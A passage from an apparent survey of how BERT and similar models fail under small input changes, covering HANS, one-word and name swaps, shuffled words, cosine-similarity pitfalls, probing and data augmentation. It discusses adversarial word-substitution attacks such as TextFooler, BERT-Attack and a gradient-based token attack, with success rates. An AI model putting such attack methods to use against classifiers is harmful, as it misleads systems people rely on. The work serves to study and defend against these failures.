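| Lexical overlap | any hypothesis made of its words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", "The doctor paid the actor" | 95% | 16% |
| Subsequence | any unbroken string of its words | "The doctor near the actor danced", "The actor danced" | 99% | 4% |
| Constituent | any complete phrase or clause in it | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", "The artist slept" | 98% | 16% |

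HANS merges neutral and contradiction into one label, so guessing would score 50%. BERT scored 84% on ordinary MNLI examples, but it labelled nearly every HANS example as entailment, so it scored far below chance wherever a surface rule gave the wrong answer.

The sentences come from 30 templates, with 1,000 examples each. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly in any order. This rules out pairs like "The student read the book" and "The book read the student", where a model could reject the second sentence just because books can't read.

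Training on MNLI encourages a model to learn these rules. The training set contains 2,158 examples that support the lexical overlap rule and only 261 that contradict it. In 133 of the 261, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle those with a separate rule about negation, which leaves 128 exceptions among 392,702 training pairs.

People find HANS harder than MNLI too. Crowd workers were right 76% of the time, even after McCoy and colleagues excluded more than half of them for failing simple control questions. Three linguists averaged 97%. But the crowd workers did about equally well on entailed and non-entailed pairs (75% and 77%), so they were not following the same rules as BERT.

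BERT probably failed even though its pre-training had captured the relevant grammar. In other tests, the same pre-trained model is good at matching verbs to their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. Yet the copy fine-tuned on MNLI got 0% on pairs that exchange the subject and object. McCoy and colleagues argue that MNLI didn't train BERT to use the grammatical information it already had. Their argument is supported by BERT's score of close to 100% after they added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training data.

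### A hundred copies of the same model

Those scores come from one fine-tuned copy of BERT. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2019) fine-tuned 100 copies on MNLI. All started from the same pre-trained weights and saw the same examples, differing only in the order of the examples and the random starting weights of the small classifier on top.

| Test | Lowest copy | Average | Highest copy |
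|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary MNLI examples | 83.6% | 84% | 84.8% |
| Exceptions to lexical overlap | 5% | 28% | 55% |
| – subject and object exchanged | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| – passive premise, active hypothesis | 0% | 1% | 4% |
| Exceptions to subsequence | 1% | 5% | 14% |
| Exceptions to constituent | 3% | 13% | 24% |

On ordinary examples, pairs of copies gave the same label 93.1% of the time on average. On examples where lexical overlap is misleading, some copies did very poorly and others did better than chance, but their MNLI scores didn't show which were which.

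*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the later discovery that copies that handle the exceptions fairly well and copies that behave like a bag-of-words model lie in separate basins of the loss landscape. A basin is a region of possible weights where training error is low, separated from other basins by weights with higher error. Fine-tuning therefore seems to lead to distinct solutions, and small chance differences in training determine which one a copy reaches.

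Large BERT does better on HANS than base BERT. Chien and Kalita (2019), in *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems*, tested one copy of large BERT, and it was right on 83.4% of the exceptions to lexical overlap, 31.4% of those to subsequence and 44.7% of those to constituent. Each figure is higher than the best result from the 100 copies of base BERT, so a lucky training run probably doesn't explain the improvement. But large BERT still always inferred "The actor helped the lawyers" from "The actor helped the lawyers, or the managers stopped the author".

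Attack results may vary between copies in the same way. If so, a success rate measured on one copy could be a poor guide to BERT in general, even if that copy has a typical score on ordinary text.

### Changing one word

HANS keeps the premise's words but changes how they combine. *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences* (Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg, 2018) instead takes premises from SNLI and replaces one word or short noun phrase to make each hypothesis. Replacing "a saxophone" with "an electric guitar" in "The man is holding a saxophone" produces a contradiction, because SNLI assumes that both sentences describe the same event. Replacing "sad" with "unhappy" produces an entailment.

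Crowd workers checked all 8,193 pairs, and every replacement word occurs in the SNLI training data. The pairs are easy for people, whose estimated accuracy is 94.1%, compared with 87.7% on SNLI itself.

Three models from before BERT scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on SNLI but only 51.9% to 65.6% on the new pairs. They correctly classified 86% to nearly 100% of the synonym pairs, but only 2% to 21% of the pairs with ordinal numbers, such as "fifth" and "16th". Both results fit a lexical overlap rule, where models tend to predict entailment when two sentences share almost every word, as they do in these pairs.

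Glockner and colleagues also found that the models learned contradictions largely one word pair at a time. One model was right on 40.2% of the contradicting pairs it had never seen in a training contradiction, and on 98.5% of those it had seen at least 100 times.

BERT did far better in Chien and Kalita's tests, where the base model scored 92.2% and the large model 94.2%, about the same as people. BERT presumably learned during pre-training which common words exclude each other, so it didn't need every pair to appear in the labelled data.

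The comparison slightly overstates BERT's advantage, because Chien and Kalita trained BERT on MNLI, whereas the best of those three earlier models scored 65.6% after training on SNLI alone. With MNLI added, that model reached 74.9%. A fourth early model, which used word relations from WordNet, reached 83.5% with SNLI alone. Contradictions make up 87% of the test set, so a model that always answered "contradiction" would score 87%. But there is no obvious reason why a model trained on balanced labels would do that, especially when the sentences are nearly identical.

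BERT can therefore tell a saxophone from a guitar, but it doesn't always combine such knowledge with the rest of the sentence. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (2020) tested one-word replacements with and without negation. Holding a poodle entails holding a dog, but negation reverses the direction, so *not* holding a dog entails not holding a poodle. A BERT model trained on SNLI was right on 94.4% of the pairs without negation but only 2.2% of those with it. Guessing would have scored much higher, so BERT must have been treating the negated sentences as if "not" were absent. After further fine-tuning on negated examples, it scored 90.0% on such examples and kept its accuracy on SNLI.

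### Changing a name

There is less room to argue over whether a swap changed the correct answer when it replaces a name than when it replaces a word with a synonym. For example, two sentences saying that the same woman sits on Facebook's management committee are still paraphrases after "Microsoft" replaces "Facebook" in both, but BERT changed its answer.

That example comes from *What's in a Name?* (2020), which describes a program that tried 50 random replacement names in each text and recorded the worst and best results. The tasks included grammar correction and coreference resolution, which means finding the expressions in a document that refer to the same person or thing. The scores are F-scores, which combine the share of correct items a model finds with the share of its answers that are correct.

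| Task | Names replaced | Original score | Worst names | Best names | Texts with no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase detection | companies | 84.8 | 79.9 | 90.0 | 86.8% |
| Grammar correction | people | 50.9 | 36.5 | 58.3 | 75% |
| Grammar correction | countries | 47.9 | 32.1 | 51.5 | 63.4% |
| Coreference resolution | people | 76.5 | 60.9 | 87.9 | 12.9% |

The last column is a strict measure, because a text counts as changed if just one of 50 substituted names changes the model's output. It is especially strict for coreference, where each text is a long document with many expressions to link. A name swap typically altered two groups of linked expressions. The fall in the score from 76.5 to 60.9 is better evidence of brittleness, since it covers only the groups that contain the replaced name.

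Question answering was almost unaffected. On SQuAD, a dataset of questions about short passages, BERT's score fell from 82.0 to 81.9, though the program tried just ten names per text. A model can often find the answer by matching the name in the question to the same name in the passage, whatever the name is.

The rarity of a name in the training data doesn't explain the failures. "Goldman" occurred in four paraphrase training pairs and "Microsoft" in more than 30, yet BERT did better with "Goldman". It also did better with "Facebook" than with "Microsoft", although "Facebook" didn't occur in the training data at all. The number of tokens in a name didn't matter either, although individual names caused odd errors. The tokenizer splits "Injuin" into "In" and "juin", and a grammar corrector deleted the name, perhaps because it treated "In" as a preposition. SpanBERT, a variant that predicts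 whole masked phrases during pre-training, was hardly more stable than BERT.

### Adding irrelevant material

Some tests leave the important words unchanged and add a distraction. In *Look at that! BERT can be easily distracted* (2021), Chaves and Richter used BERT without fine-tuning and compared the probabilities it gave to singular and plural verbs in a gap. In "The lawyer ___ upset", BERT always preferred the singular. They then put other clauses in front, as in "The engineers handling the asbestos removal from our buildings said the lawyer ___ upset". The subject is still next to the verb, so the plural noun "engineers" should not affect the choice of verb.

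BERT still reliably preferred the correct verb for forms of "be", but after a singular subject it showed no reliable preference for the singular forms of "become", "get", "look" and "sound". GPT-2, a model of similar size that processes text from left to right, chose the correct verb throughout.

In a harder version, several clauses also separated the subject from its verb ("it was the cousin who I think you said ___ upset"). When the separation was longest, BERT chose the right form of "be" 80% of the time, but scored only 50% to 68% with the other verbs. GPT-2 scored 100% with "be" and 72% to 100% with the others. People averaged 77% with "be", so BERT's 80% isn't a sign of brittleness. Chaves and Richter didn't test people on the other verbs, which makes BERT's lower scores harder to judge. They suggest that BERT learned agreement verb by verb, since "said the lawyer is" is far more common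 than "said the lawyer seems".

These errors can't come from fine-tuning, because there was none. Fine-tuned models also have trouble with distractions. Chien and Kalita tested BERT on a set of altered MNLI examples, many with an empty phrase such as "and true is true" added. Base BERT averaged 74.3%, compared with 84.2% on the originals, though the set also includes misspellings and antonyms.

### Shuffling the words

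If a classifier relies on individual words, it should often give the same answer when they are reordered into nonsense. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) sorted the words of MNLI hypotheses alphabetically. "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa still predicted entailment, with a probability of 97%.

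Across MNLI, RoBERTa gave the same answer 79.1% of the time after the words in each example were sorted. If its answers to nonsense were unrelated to its original ones, that figure would be about 33%. Averaged over several kinds of damage, including dropped and repeated words, RoBERTa kept 71.7% of its answers and base BERT kept 67.1%.

In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) compared tasks by taking examples that BERT, RoBERTa and a related model, ALBERT, had classified correctly and shuffling the words of one sentence in each. In a separate test, they swapped two nouns, which usually leaves the sentence grammatical. The examples were split evenly between two labels, so a model that gave every altered example the same label would still get 50% right.

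| Task | Correct answers kept after shuffling | After exchanging two nouns |
|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? | 50.7% | 71.8% |
| Does the premise entail the hypothesis? | 75.7% | 85.9% |
| Are the two questions duplicates? | 83.2% | 86.9% |
| Are the two sentences paraphrases? | 83.9% | 96.5% |
| Is the review positive? | 84.0% | 97.8% |
| Does the passage answer the question? | 89.4% | 94.3% |

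The grammar task is the exception, because the models correctly rejected nearly every shuffled sentence. BERT therefore has information about word order and uses it when the labels depend on it.

Some numbers in the last column are not evidence against the models, because exchanging two nouns seldom makes a review more positive. The results on duplicate questions are more troubling. The models usually kept their answers there, even though a swap could turn "How can smoking marijuana give you lung cancer?" into "How can smoking cancer give you lung marijuana?"

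In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in both the premise and the hypothesis 100 times for each example. RoBERTa correctly labeled at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of MNLI examples, compared with 90.6% of the unshuffled examples. This comparison means little, because a model that guessed at random each time would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries.

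When RoBERTa had classified the original correctly, it gave the correct label to 70.7% of the shuffled versions on average, and DistilBERT did so for 77.5%. A pure bag-of-words model would score 100%, because shuffling doesn't change which words are present. Both encoders are well short of that, but much closer to it than you would expect from models that are supposed to use context.

Newer generative models can be over-stable too, as *Small Edits, Big Consequences* found with programming problems.

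### What a shuffled sentence still reveals

Some of this stability is reasonable. Pham and colleagues' shuffled review "'s thrilling film are performances the" is obviously positive, and a model that called it negative would be worse. Word order also matters less when the words allow only one sensible arrangement, and the same is true of letters. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) reports that few English words become indistinguishable from another word when their letters are scrambled. "Form" and "from" do, but context usually shows which one the writer meant.

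People can recover some answers from shuffled inference examples, but not many. Sinha and colleagues gave 200 shuffled pairs to two experts, who chose the correct label 58.1% and 37.8% of the time, compared with about 33% for guessing. The experimenters had selected only pairs that RoBERTa labelled correctly. Gupta and colleagues' crowd workers were right on 35% of damaged inputs and 77% of intact ones. Some of the damaged inputs were altered more severely than by shuffling, such as sentences reduced to a single word.

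The other objection is that nobody taught the models to reject nonsense. An inference model must choose one of three labels, none of which means "this is not a sentence". Gupta and colleagues added a fourth label, "invalid", and trained RoBERTa with damaged examples. It then recognised 97.1% of damaged MNLI inputs, while its accuracy on intact ones fell from 87.3% to 85.4%. Sinha and colleagues trained RoBERTa to give each label equal probability when the text was shuffled. The share of examples with at least one correctly labelled shuffle fell from 98.4% to 32.8%, with no loss of accuracy on unshuffled text. A model that gave every shuffled pair the same label would score about a third, so the training probably removed nearly all of the model's tendency to label shuffled text as if it were intact.

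These objections considerably weaken the evidence from shuffled text. They don't apply to HANS or to the mirrored arguments, where every sentence is grammatical and the correct answer is one of the available labels, so those tests are better evidence that BERT can be over-stable.

### How one rule can cause both faults

Over-sensitivity and over-stability look like opposites, but a single rule can cause both. Imagine a sentiment classifier that gives each word a weight w and adds up the weights:

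score = w(x₁) + w(x₂) + … + w(xₙ)

A classifier that scores a text by adding up a weight w(x) for each word x answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Reordering the words leaves the sum unchanged, so the answer stays the same even when the new order changes the meaning. Replacing a word x with x′ changes the score by w(x′) − w(x), regardless of the other words in the text. If this moves the score across zero, the answer changes, even if no reader would change theirs. RoBERTa's mistake when "neatest" replaced "dullest" in a sarcastic review looks much like this.

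The lexical overlap rule has the same two effects in natural language inference. An example is a model that is given the premise "The doctor visited the lawyer" and predicts entailment only if the premise contains every word of the hypothesis.

| Hypothesis | Correct answer | Answer from the rule | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The lawyer visited the doctor" | not entailed | entailed | over-stability |
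| "The doctor visited the attorney" | entailed | not entailed | over-sensitivity |

BERT must use more than word overlap, or it would have failed Glockner and colleagues' synonym pairs and kept its answer after every shuffle. But a model that gives overlap too much weight should still have both faults to a lesser degree. Chen and colleagues' results on MNLI fit this explanation. BERT often changed its answer after a synonym swap and often kept it after an antonym swap.

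The rule doesn't explain everything. Replacing "Facebook" with "Microsoft" in both sentences changed BERT's answer, even though the overlap between the sentences stayed the same and neither name is evidence for or against a paraphrase. The change must have some other cause, perhaps in how BERT represents the two names.

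## Measurements of how BERT's internal vectors move when a word changes

Researchers compare a model's vectors for a text before and after a word swap to find out whether BERT's errors after the swap come from how it represents the words. This comparison is difficult because the usual measure of similarity can be badly misleading.

### What cosine similarity hides

The cosine similarity of two vectors u and v, each with d numbers, is

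cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d v_d) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

where ‖u‖ is the length of u, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

The vectors (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1) have a cosine of 100/101, or about 0.99, because the products of their matching numbers add up to 100 and each vector has length √101. But they agree only in their first number. Without it, they would be (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. If the first number is about 10 for every word, it doesn't help distinguish one word from another, but it makes all their vectors look similar when measured by cosine.

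Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured the average cosine between the vectors of randomly chosen words in different sentences. If the vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the average would be about 0. It was higher than that in every layer of BERT and generally rose towards the upper layers, and in the last layer of GPT-2 it was almost 1. The vectors in both models therefore lie in a narrow cone.

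A raw cosine means little without this baseline. If random words average 0.99, two uses of the same word with a cosine of 0.95 are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the random-word average for the layer from each measurement. Even after this correction, vectors for the same word in different sentences become less similar in higher layers. The vectors for stop words such as "the" and "of" vary more across sentences than those for most words, although stop words have few meanings. So a word's vector can change a good deal when only the surrounding words change.

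Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of the cone to a handful of dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so they could calculate how much each dimension contributed. In BERT's eleventh layer, pairs of random words had an average cosine of 0.51, and one of the 768 dimensions supplied 88% of it. When they removed that dimension and recalculated the cosines, the new values explained only 4.6% of the variation in the old ones, so that dimension had almost entirely determined which words counted as similar.

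Timkey and van Schijndel set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much a model's word predictions changed. The dimensions that dominated cosine similarity did not dominate the predictions, although the mismatch was smaller in BERT's final layer than in other models. These dimensions had unusual values mainly for full stops and the first token of a text.

There are two simple repairs. One is to standardise each dimension,

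z = (x − μ) / σ,

where μ and σ are its mean and standard deviation over many words. The other is to rank the numbers within each vector and correlate the ranks, which gives Spearman's rank correlation. Both methods brought the similarities closer to human ratings of word pairs in almost every layer. They also removed an apparent decline in quality towards the top of the network, so the upper layers had kept the information about word meaning after all.

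### Common words look less alike than they are

Word frequency also distorts cosine similarity. In *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity*, Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2022) used pairs of sentences that share a word, with expert judgements of whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "avoid" has the same meaning in "I try to avoid the company of gamblers" and "We avoided the ball". They counted a pair as having the same meaning if the cosine between the shared word's two BERT vectors was above 0.8, the threshold that worked best on their training examples. For the most frequent tenth of the words, experts had marked 54% of pairs as having the same meaning, but only 25% had a cosine above the threshold.

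This is probably because BERT spreads the vectors of a common word over a larger region. For each of about 40,000 words, Zhou and colleagues took ten vectors from different sentences and calculated the smallest sphere containing them all. The sphere's radius correlated at 0.62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. They argue that as the sphere grows, a smaller share of the word's vectors falls within any given angle of another word's vector. But correcting for frequency is not easy. Adding frequency to a model that predicts human similarity ratings from the cosine raised the explained variation only from 44.3% to 44.6%.

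This matters when comparing attacks, because BERT-Attack mostly inserts common words and TextFooler mostly rare ones. If BERT-Attack's swaps appeared to move the vectors further, some of the difference could arise because its words are more common.

### What one changed letter does

Matthews, Starr and van Schijndel (2024), in *Semantics or spelling?*, changed one random letter in each of 68,725 words and compared the model's final-layer vectors before and after. When a word had several tokens, they averaged their vectors. They tested each word first on its own, then in a 100-word passage where it naturally occurred.

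Without context, the rank correlation for words that are normally a single token was only 0.2 to 0.5, even though several models, including RoBERTa, had average cosines close to 1, which would suggest that the misspelling barely changed their vectors. Context raised the similarity notably for BERT but made almost no difference for RoBERTa. Even with 100 words of context, the rank correlation averaged about 0.5 for single-token words and approached 1 only for words that the tokenizer already splits into many pieces.

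Tokenization explains this pattern. BERT's tokenizer splits "contenders" into "contender" and "s", but "contelders" into "con", "tel" and "ders". The two versions share no tokens, so BERT receives entirely different input vectors for the word. When a word has many tokens, changing a letter usually leaves some of them intact. Most English words in the test had only one or two, so a changed letter tended to leave few or none intact.

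Matthews and colleagues conclude that changing one letter loses 40% to 60% of a word's "semantic identity", even with context. Their measurements don't support such a figure. They seem to have subtracted the rank correlation from 1, but a correlation is not a percentage of meaning. They could just as well have squared it first, as statisticians do to get the share of variation explained, and a correlation of 0.5 would then imply a loss of 75% instead of 50%.

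The vectors also contain information about spelling, grammar and position, and most of the change may be in that information. BERT predicts individual tokens from its final layer, so the vectors there should differ when the tokens do. Some edits would also turn one word into another, such as "bank" into "band", and the vectors should then move a lot. The 0.5 would be easier to interpret alongside the correlation between two unrelated words, and between two ordinary uses of the same word.

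The result is also about spelling rather than synonyms. A synonym is a real word that has usually appeared in BERT's pre-training data, so it might move the vectors much less than "contelders" does, or differently. The finding that a long and helpful context doesn't necessarily cancel the effect of a change in the input tokens still carries over.

### Synonyms and antonyms

*Using Paraphrases to Study Properties of Contextual Embeddings* (2022) reports an average cosine of 0.76 (standard deviation 0.12) in BERT's last layer for pairs of single words that people had given the highest possible rating as paraphrases. Timkey and van Schijndel's averages for random words in BERT were 0.51 in the eleventh layer, 0.40 in the tenth and lower in the others. The texts differ, so this comparison is rough, but BERT clearly places good synonyms closer together than random words.

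The exceptions resemble Matthews and colleagues' results. Pairs with a misspelling, such as "completly", had low cosines. "1.350" and "1.35" were close together while "79.0" and "seventy-nine" were far apart, so form seems to matter as well as meaning.

A high cosine for synonyms is useful only if antonyms score lower, and often they don't. *Beyond Cosine Similarity* (2026), which describes a large graph of Turkish synonyms, reviews evidence that the vectors for pairs like "hot" and "cold" can be as similar as those for true synonyms. The studies it cites found the same problem in newer models, even those trained specifically to produce vectors for search. It arises because opposites occur in the same contexts, which is also why BERT-Attack suggests antonyms.

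Whole-sentence vectors have the same weakness. *The Daunting Dilemma with Sentence Encoders* (2023) compares each original sentence S with a paraphrase P and with a version A that contains an antonym. The difference

cos(S, P) − cos(S, A)

should be positive, because only the paraphrase keeps the meaning. For all five sentence encoders in the test, it was between −0.3 and 0 for most sentences, so the sentence with the antonym was usually closer to the original. The comparison is a hard one, since a paraphrase may rewrite the whole sentence while the antonym version keeps most of the words. But a filter for word swaps faces the same difficulty. A high score may show only that most of the words are still there.

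The vectors may still encode the distinction between synonyms and antonyms. *Intuitive Contrasting Map for Antonym Embeddings* (2020) describes a classifier that learned to tell synonym pairs from antonym pairs using fixed word vectors from fastText. It recovered more than 70% of the relations, although the cosine separates the two kinds of pair poorly. Those vectors are much simpler than BERT's, but the same principle applies to both. The cosine gives one number for the whole vector, and a difference in meaning can lie in a few directions that hardly affect it.

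A fine-tuned classifier can learn to use those directions. In *CLINE*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2021) tested BERT on film reviews that people had edited slightly to reverse the sentiment. BERT classified 92.2% of the original reviews correctly and 89.8% of the edited ones. Most of the words were unchanged, so a general-purpose similarity score would probably have been high, yet BERT usually detected the change in sentiment. It did worse on SNLI, where small edits that changed the label lowered its accuracy from 89.8% to 73.0%.

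Their paper also includes a film review that shows both faults. BERT correctly labelled "creepy but ultimately unsatisfying thriller" as negative. Replacing "ultimately" with "lastly" changed the label to positive, while replacing "unsatisfying" with "satisfying" left it negative.

### Whether the grammar survives a swap

Researchers can also test whether a vector still contains a particular piece of information, instead of measuring how far the vector moves. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's vectors while the model stays fixed.

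La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, trained probes to recover grammar. One probe reconstructed the tree that links each word to the word it depends on, and another found its root, usually the main verb. They then replaced up to two words per sentence with words from WordNet's synonym lists, trying several versions and keeping the one that most reduced the probe's performance. For comparison, they included Word2Vec and GloVe, which give each word a single vector regardless of context.

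| Vectors | Fall in correct tree links (percentage points) | Fall in roots found (percentage points) | Cosine of original and altered sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 11 | 53 | 0.92 |
| GloVe | 24 | 44 | 0.94 |
| BERT, fifth layer from the top | 25 | 60 | 0.93 |
| BERT, last layer | 16 | 50 | 0.90 |
| RoBERTa, last layer | 18 | 53 | 0.98 |

The probes' accuracy collapsed while the cosines stayed high, which is further evidence that a high cosine guarantees little. In Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements, random words in RoBERTa's last layer have an average cosine of about 0.75, far higher than in BERT's, so RoBERTa's 0.98 isn't a sign of greater stability than BERT's 0.90.

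La Malfa and colleagues conclude that the models' representation of grammar is brittle, but their word swaps are weak evidence for this. The swaps were meant to preserve grammar but not meaning, and an automatic parser confirmed that they changed the parse trees very little on average. However, the search kept the worst case for each sentence, and some of those are strange. "Environment Canada spokeswoman" became "surround Canada spokeswoman", and "close to the Hudson River" became "finis to the Hudson River". Because "surround" is a verb, a probe that no longer finds the original tree for that phrase may be right.

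The probes may also be at fault. Each was a network with roughly ten million parameters, trained only on unaltered sentences. A network of that size can memorise which words tend to be roots, and would then fail on an unfamiliar word even if the vectors still contained the grammar. The Word2Vec results also suggest this, because the root probe lost as much accuracy as it did with RoBERTa even though Word2Vec's vectors for the unchanged words cannot move. La Malfa and colleagues name overfitted probes as one likely cause.

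They also fine-tuned BERT on film reviews and found that the probes then recovered less of the grammar. Sentiment labels seldom depend on the details of a syntax tree, so fine-tuning did little to preserve them.

### What a probe can and cannot establish

A successful probe may find structure that the model doesn't use. *Perturbation* (Rozner and Shain, 2026) reviews the evidence that probes can learn a property themselves instead of reading it from the model. More powerful methods, which search for a direction in the vectors that controls the model's output, have found such directions even in untrained networks with random weights.

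Their alternative is to look at what a model learns from a single example. They briefly fine-tune a model to prefer the made-up word "glam" to "duck" in "A duck quacks", then check how this affects other sentences. If o is the original word, a the new one, and p and p̃ the model's probabilities before and after the training, the effect on another sentence is

R = log [ (p̃(a) / p(a)) · (p(o) / p̃(o)) ]

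A large R means the lesson transferred. If it transfers to sentences about ducks as animals but not to sentences about duck as food, the model must be treating the two senses differently.

In one experiment, the lesson was to drop the ending "-er", either from nouns like "teacher" or from comparatives like "taller". In an untrained copy of large RoBERTa, the lesson transferred only between words that shared a token. In the trained model, it transferred strongly within each class (an average R of 1.73) and not at all between classes (0.003). Rozner and Shain also scored how well the transfer separated the two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The trained model scored 0.89 and the untrained one 0.52.

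Matthews and colleagues' experiment seems to show that these models rely heavily on tokens, but this one suggests that training makes RoBERTa's representations depend less on shared tokens and more on the kind of word. The two results are compatible, because a model can group familiar words by grammar and sense and still represent a misspelled word badly. But it is too strong to claim that such models respond only to a word's surface form.

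### Vectors that respond to phrases

Alleman, Mamou and colleagues (2021), in *Syntactic Perturbations Reveal Representational Correlates of Hierarchical Phrase Structure*, found similar evidence for grammar without training a probe. They swapped words within a sentence and measured how far BERT's vectors moved. In "The old dog chased a cat", swapping "old" and "dog" stays within a phrase, while swapping "dog" and "chased" crosses a phrase boundary. Both edits swap neighbouring words, so they should have about the same effect if BERT ignored phrases.

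The measure avoids the worst faults of the cosine. Alleman and colleagues standardised every dimension and put the altered sentence's vectors back in the original order, so that they compared each word with itself. For a sentence of T words with d numbers each, the distortion is

D = ‖Z − Z′‖ / √(T d)

where Z and Z′ contain all the standardised numbers for the original and altered sentence. If the altered vectors were unrelated to the originals, each pair of numbers would differ by 2 on average after squaring, so D would be about √2, or 1.41. This gives the scale a meaningful upper reference point.

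Exchanging two words across a phrase boundary moved BERT's vectors further than exchanging two words within a phrase. The vectors also moved further when more boundaries separated the two words, and this effect was stronger in higher layers. Exchanging longer stretches of text moved the vectors less if each stretch was a complete phrase than if it was a fragment of the same length.

Words in the same phrase often occur together, so BERT might only have been responding to familiar combinations. Alleman and colleagues checked this by comparing word pairs that often occur together with pairs that don't. The effect of phrase boundaries remained in both groups. Changes in the attention weights explained part of the effect.

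These experiments reordered words instead of replacing them, so they don't show how BERT responds to a synonym. They do show that its vectors depend on more than which words are present. Shuffling a review changes BERT's vectors, which makes it more puzzling that shuffling has little effect on fine-tuned sentiment classifiers, as Pham and colleagues found.

### Following a change through the layers

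Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, compared how six kinds of damage to Wikipedia text affect GPT-2 and Qwen2.5. Neither model is an encoder, so the results apply only loosely to BERT. Loss is the average of −log p over the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave each token. Output divergence is the share of the model's generated continuation that changes, from 0 to 1. The figures are for the smallest GPT-2 at a 30% rate of damage.

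| Damage | Loss | Output divergence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 0 |
| Synonyms from WordNet | 5.43 | 0.42 |
| Shuffled tokens | 6.02 | 0.39 |
| Keyboard typos | 7.19 | 0.80 |
| Random characters | 7.21 | 0.88 |
| Random words | 7.38 | 0.57 |
| Random tokens | 8.57 | 0.58 |

Synonyms raised the loss least, making the average token about 4.5 times less likely, compared with about 32 times for random words. GPT-2 therefore distinguishes a synonym from an arbitrary word, even though many of WordNet's synonyms have the wrong sense for the sentence. The rows for typos and random characters are not comparable with the others, because changing 30% of the characters damages most of the words.

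The loss also rises when the model assigns low probability to the replacement words. A human reader would find "Finis to the Hudson River" surprising too, so a higher loss does not necessarily mean the model has made an error.

Chan and colleagues compared whole layers using centred kernel alignment, which measures whether two sets of vectors have the same overall pattern. They first removed the five dimensions with the highest variance, to avoid the problem that Timkey and van Schijndel had found. The similarity generally fell as the damage increased. However, they acknowledge that the measurement is flawed for synonyms. If a two-token synonym replaces a one-token word, every later word moves along by one position and is compared with its neighbour, so part of the apparent change comes from this misalignment.

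A larger internal change also didn't go with a larger rise in loss. When random tokens replaced 30% of the text, the estimated number of independent directions in which the vectors vary changed more in the GPT-2 models than in the Qwen models. But the GPT-2 models' loss rose less, by about 0.86. The two families split text into tokens differently, so their losses are not strictly comparable.

The choice of replacement tokens mattered as well as their number. An attack that used the model's gradients to pick harmful tokens raised GPT-2's loss to 11.03, compared with 8.52 for random tokens in the same positions. The attack also changed the internal vectors more. Average results for random replacements therefore give little idea of how much a targeted search can change the vectors or raise the loss.

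### From a moved vector to a changed answer

A classifier's answer can flip when the vector C it uses moves slightly, and can stay the same when C moves a lot. The three-number vectors give an example of each, where the score is w · C with w = (0, 1, −1) and the answer is "positive" if the score is above zero.

| Vector C | Cosine with (10, 1, 0) | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | positive |
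| (10, 0, 1) | 0.99 | −1 | negative |
| (−10, 1, 0) | −0.98 | 1 | positive |

When a word swap changes the vector C to C′, the score changes by w · (C′ − C), where w is the classifier's weight vector. The cosine between C and C′ is computed without w. Judging the swap's effect requires comparing the change in score with the original score, and the classifier's output probabilities already show how they compare.

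A property that a probe can recover from BERT's vectors may not affect the model's answer. The BERT model that McCoy and colleagues tested on HANS made little use of the grammar it had learned in pre-training, and a probe on the pre-trained vectors would not have revealed this.

Intervening in the network gives stronger evidence. Chan and colleagues ran GPT-2 on a damaged text, replaced one attention head's output with its value from the undamaged text, and measured how much of the original prediction returned. Across the 144 heads, the amount recovered after random token substitution correlated strongly (0.76) with how much a head tends to promote the tokens it attends to. This method could in principle show where in BERT a harmful synonym disrupts the prediction. But the two texts must have the same number of tokens, so Chan and colleagues left synonym swaps out of that experiment.

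## Experiments that change the training and measure the effect on brittleness

If some part of BERT's training makes the model brittle, training without that part should make it less brittle. Experiments that test this can give stronger evidence about causes than word counts or vector measurements, because the researchers intervene instead of only observing. Most are imperfect tests, though, because their designers usually wanted a defence, and a change that works as a defence often alters several things at once.

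### Adding unfamiliar words to the training data

Many attacks insert words that BERT has rarely or never seen during fine-tuning. Hauser and colleagues tested whether BERT copes better once it has seen such words. Their procedure has four steps for each batch of training texts:

1. Use gradients to find the 40% of words that most affect BERT's output, leaving out stop words.
2. For each such word w, list all words whose counter-fitted vectors have a cosine similarity to w above 0.5.
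3. Pick a replacement v at random, with a probability proportional to 1 − cos(w, v). This favours the less similar words, as the attacks do.
4. Add the altered texts to the batch with their original labels.

This augmentation reduced TextFooler's success rate from 84.99% to 52.37% on AG News and from 90.47% to 29.79% on Yelp, while accuracy on unaltered text barely changed. Augmentation also helped against more careful swaps. When TextFooler had to keep word similarity above 0.8 and sentence similarity above 0.9, its success rate fell from 7.5% to 4.5% on AG News and from 11.1% to 2.9% on Yelp.

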